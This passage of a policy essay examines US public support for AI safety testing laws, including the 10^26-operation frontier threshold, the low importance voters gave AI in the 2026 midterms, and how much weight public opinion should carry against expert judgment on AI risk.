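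A lawmaker could find out fairly cheaply whether the public supports a particular bill. A pollster could ask half the sample about "independent review before release" and the other half about "a yearly check, by a firm the company chooses, of whether the company followed its own safety plan". The polls described so far did not make that comparison. In California, support for SB 1047 among those who took a side ranged from 38% to 75% depending on how the bill was described, so support for a particular bill might well differ from 89%.

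### Models below the threshold

Verasight asked about AI companies' "most powerful AI systems", while the three state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's definition counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes, so a company can't stay below the limit by moving computation to a later stage.

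A powerful model can stay below California's threshold of 10^26 operations if it is trained efficiently. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has clarified that its figures include the later stages of training. If so, those models fall outside California's definition, which counts every stage.

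SB 53's reporting duties apply only to frontier models, so on paper a company could release a very capable model below the limit without summarising any tests. An Illinois auditor would have no reason to ask about that model either.

Anthropic's strongest models may still be covered. A reply to the forum post points out that Kaplan said only "most", so Fable and Mythos may have used more. In that case the state laws would apply to the single most powerful model, which is perhaps what Verasight's respondents had in mind, but would miss strong models just behind it. The public may also have lost little information because of the gap so far, since leading developers voluntarily publish more than the laws require.

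The gap will probably widen. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year, a dangerous model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 0.75 × 10^26 in two years. It would be just as dangerous, but no state would require a report on it.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition, but only the legislature can change it. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and lets the Commission add models below that threshold. A lower threshold in the states would cover more harmless models, but it would add little burden for small companies because most of the duties apply only to large ones.

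Defining frontier models by ability would fit the poll questions better. But a company knows how much computation it has used before it knows what the model can do, and it could dispute the choice of ability test. Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies base their self-imposed limits on it. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so a law that relied on it alone could miss much of the danger. A more practical rule might cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any other model that performs about as well on common tests.

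### How few people vote on AI

Legislators risk less by ignoring a view that seldom affects votes. By that measure, AI was a minor issue in 2026. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters could name any issue as the most important to their vote. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the most important problem facing the country. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September survey of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last among 13 issues. An AI safety advocate's organisation paid for that survey and had no obvious reason to understate the issue's importance.

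In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). But Republican pollster Brent Buchanan told a Newsweek event that AI had driven only 1% of votes.

Both results can be right, because the exit poll let voters call any number of issues a major factor, whereas Buchanan's respondents had to say what drove their vote. Someone who voted mainly on prices might also blame data centres for a higher electricity bill. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) makes this argument, and adds that hardly anyone would have named data centres as the top issue two years earlier.

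Much of that anger was about data centres. Their opponents won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, Mills reports, and voters objected to electricity costs, water use and environmental damage. Someone who votes against a nearby data centre might never hear that a legislator has weakened an audit rule, and the exit poll provides little evidence of how that person would react. Hashim and colleagues make a better case that AI safety matters in elections. They argue that a small group that votes on one issue can decide a close race, as has happened with abortion and guns.

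Low salience has one advantage for supporters of testing, since neither party has made the issue its own. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

Many voters have not yet heard their own party take a strong position, and hearing one could change their answers. Attaching Sanders's name to public ownership of AI companies lowered Republican support for it, while 90% of Trump voters supported testing when pollsters presented it as a White House plan. Republican support would probably fall if Democrats passed a testing law in 2027 and Trump attacked it, and might rise if he signed it. Lawmakers can't estimate the size of either change from the 2026 percentages.

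Voters are also unsure who is responsible. When Fox News asked them to choose one regulator in December 2025, they split among the industry, the states and Congress. In May 2026, when they could choose several, 54% assigned a great deal of responsibility to the technology industry, 51% to the federal government and 39% to the states.

### When popular policies become law

American legislatures fail to pass many popular policies. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, examined 1,779 survey questions about proposed federal policies from 1981 to 2002. It reported that even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, examined 39 policies across the states and found that state policy matched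 majority opinion only about half the time. It matched more often when the issue was prominent.

A legislator who votes against a popular but obscure rule will rarely lose an election over it, while the companies that have to follow the rule study it closely. Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business tends to win on complicated questions that few voters follow. Model testing fits that description well, but the AI industry is divided. Anthropic has funded candidates who favour binding rules, and the president of OpenAI has helped fund a group that opposes many of them.

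Support can also shrink when opponents start to campaign. In 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, a disclosure rule that would have required labels on genetically modified food. A September poll for the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times found 61% in favour and 25% opposed. Food and seed companies then spent about $45 million arguing that the measure would raise grocery bills and that its exemptions made no sense, and in November 51% voted no.

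Background checks for gun buyers also did worse in votes than in polls. National polls put support near 90% in 2013, but a Senate proposal failed that April with 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed. In 2016, Maine's voters narrowly rejected a background-check measure, and Nevada's passed one with just over 50%. The measures were more detailed than the poll questions, and gun owners cared intensely about them.

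Nobody has a comparable attachment to untested AI models, so support for AI testing might hold up better. In the Maryland surveys, support also persisted after respondents read five opposing arguments. But reading arguments in a questionnaire is much milder than seeing two months of advertisements, particularly from one's own party.

### Illinois, Congress and the midterms

Republican legislators will vote for mandatory audits, as they did in Illinois. The state's AI Safety Measures Act passed the House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to Perez. Democrats held 78 House seats and 40 Senate seats, so at least 32 Republican representatives and 12 Republican senators must have voted for it. These margins are impressive for a bill that several trade groups opposed. But OpenAI had endorsed the bill and there was no partisan fight over it, so we can infer little from the vote about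 how a similar bill would fare in one.

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. One of them would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, but bipartisan public support had not been enough to get it a floor vote.

Gage puts spending by AI-focused political groups at $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million from groups that favour lighter regulation and $44.4 million from groups that favour safety rules or want to curb the industry's power. Money from the AI industry and its investors went to both sides. Anthropic gave $40 million to the Public First network, which backs binding rules for frontier developers. Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among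 the main funders of Leading the Future, which wants a single federal law that overrides state laws.

Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), but most of its own Republican candidates lost too. Gage also credits two more populist groups with defeating all 11 of their targets. That count includes Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten targets were Republicans, and many of them would probably have lost anyway in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

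The same caution applies to Newsweek's finding that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were AI boosters. The count doesn't show whether boosters lost more often than other Republicans in similar districts, so on its own it isn't evidence that boosting AI contributed to their defeats.

Commentators disagree about how much AI helped the Democrats. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes their victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, points to anger over data centres in important races. Reason agrees that data centres mattered, but reports that Democrats who featured them in advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI decided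 people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. That seems the safest reading, because few voters named AI as their main concern.

Hashim nevertheless thinks the election made a strong federal law much more likely, and expects one in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The day after the election, Democrats seemed on course for as many as 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes. The president would also have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of each house would have to override a veto. If Hashim is right, the law will result mainly from an election that voters decided on other issues.

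### Judging a risk without knowing the methods

Most people know little about model testing. More than half of Verasight's respondents did not know enough about the June dispute to say whom they trusted, and using AI may not help much. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, based on a survey of 5,154 adults, concludes that use seems to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right to competent political decisions, and that an ignorant majority can violate that right. On his view, 89% support for a testing rule gives lawmakers no reason to pass one.

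The usual reply is that a decision about risk requires both an estimate of the risk and a judgment about whether to accept it. A virologist may be able to estimate that releasing a certain model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a deadly epidemic each year, but virology can't settle whether faster medical research is worth that risk or who should bear it. Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that choices about such weapons are moral as well as technical, and that technical experts have no special competence in the moral part. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Thomas Christiano proposed a division of labour in which citizens choose a society's aims, and legislators and experts work out how to achieve them.

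The public seems to want roughly this arrangement, and to want a say without designing the tests itself. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, people most wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to determine how advanced AI develops, and technology companies came fourth.

Aims and methods are harder to separate in practice than in Christiano's division. In the simulated hospital network, for example, a break-in rate of 10% might be considered acceptable and one of 40% dangerous. If each model gets ten attempts and the rule allows up to two break-ins, the dangerous model has about a 17% chance of passing, and the acceptable one has about a 7% chance of failing. If the rule allows none, the dangerous model has only a 0.6% chance of passing, but the acceptable one has about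 a 65% chance of failing. A statistician can calculate these figures and reduce both errors by running more attempts. But choosing between the rules means deciding how many useful models to hold back to stop a dangerous one, which is partly a question of values.

Experts can therefore make political choices without anyone noticing, including themselves. The remedy is to require them to state such choices openly, in terms legislators can understand, so that legislators can overrule them. Britain did something similar with mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment that uses a small amount of genetic material from a second woman to prevent inherited disease. Public opinion helped settle whether to permit the treatment, but no one asked the public how to perform it. The fertility regulator consulted the public on the ethics, with workshops where people could learn about the treatment before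 giving a view, while a separate scientific panel reviewed its safety. Parliament voted to allow the treatment in 2015, and the regulator decides each application.

In the case of AI, majority support similarly gives lawmakers good reason to require that someone outside the company examine a dangerous model and that the public learn the result. They can't use it to decide whether to set a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, or how many times to run a test.

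Majority support also counts against letting each large developer decide in its own safety framework how much catastrophic risk is too much, as the laws in California, New York and Illinois do. That choice has little to do with technical expertise, and it is the part of the release decision on which the public has the strongest claim to be heard, but the laws leave it to the company that profits from the release. A legislature could set the limit itself, or approve one proposed by a public body, and then let specialists work out how to test for it.
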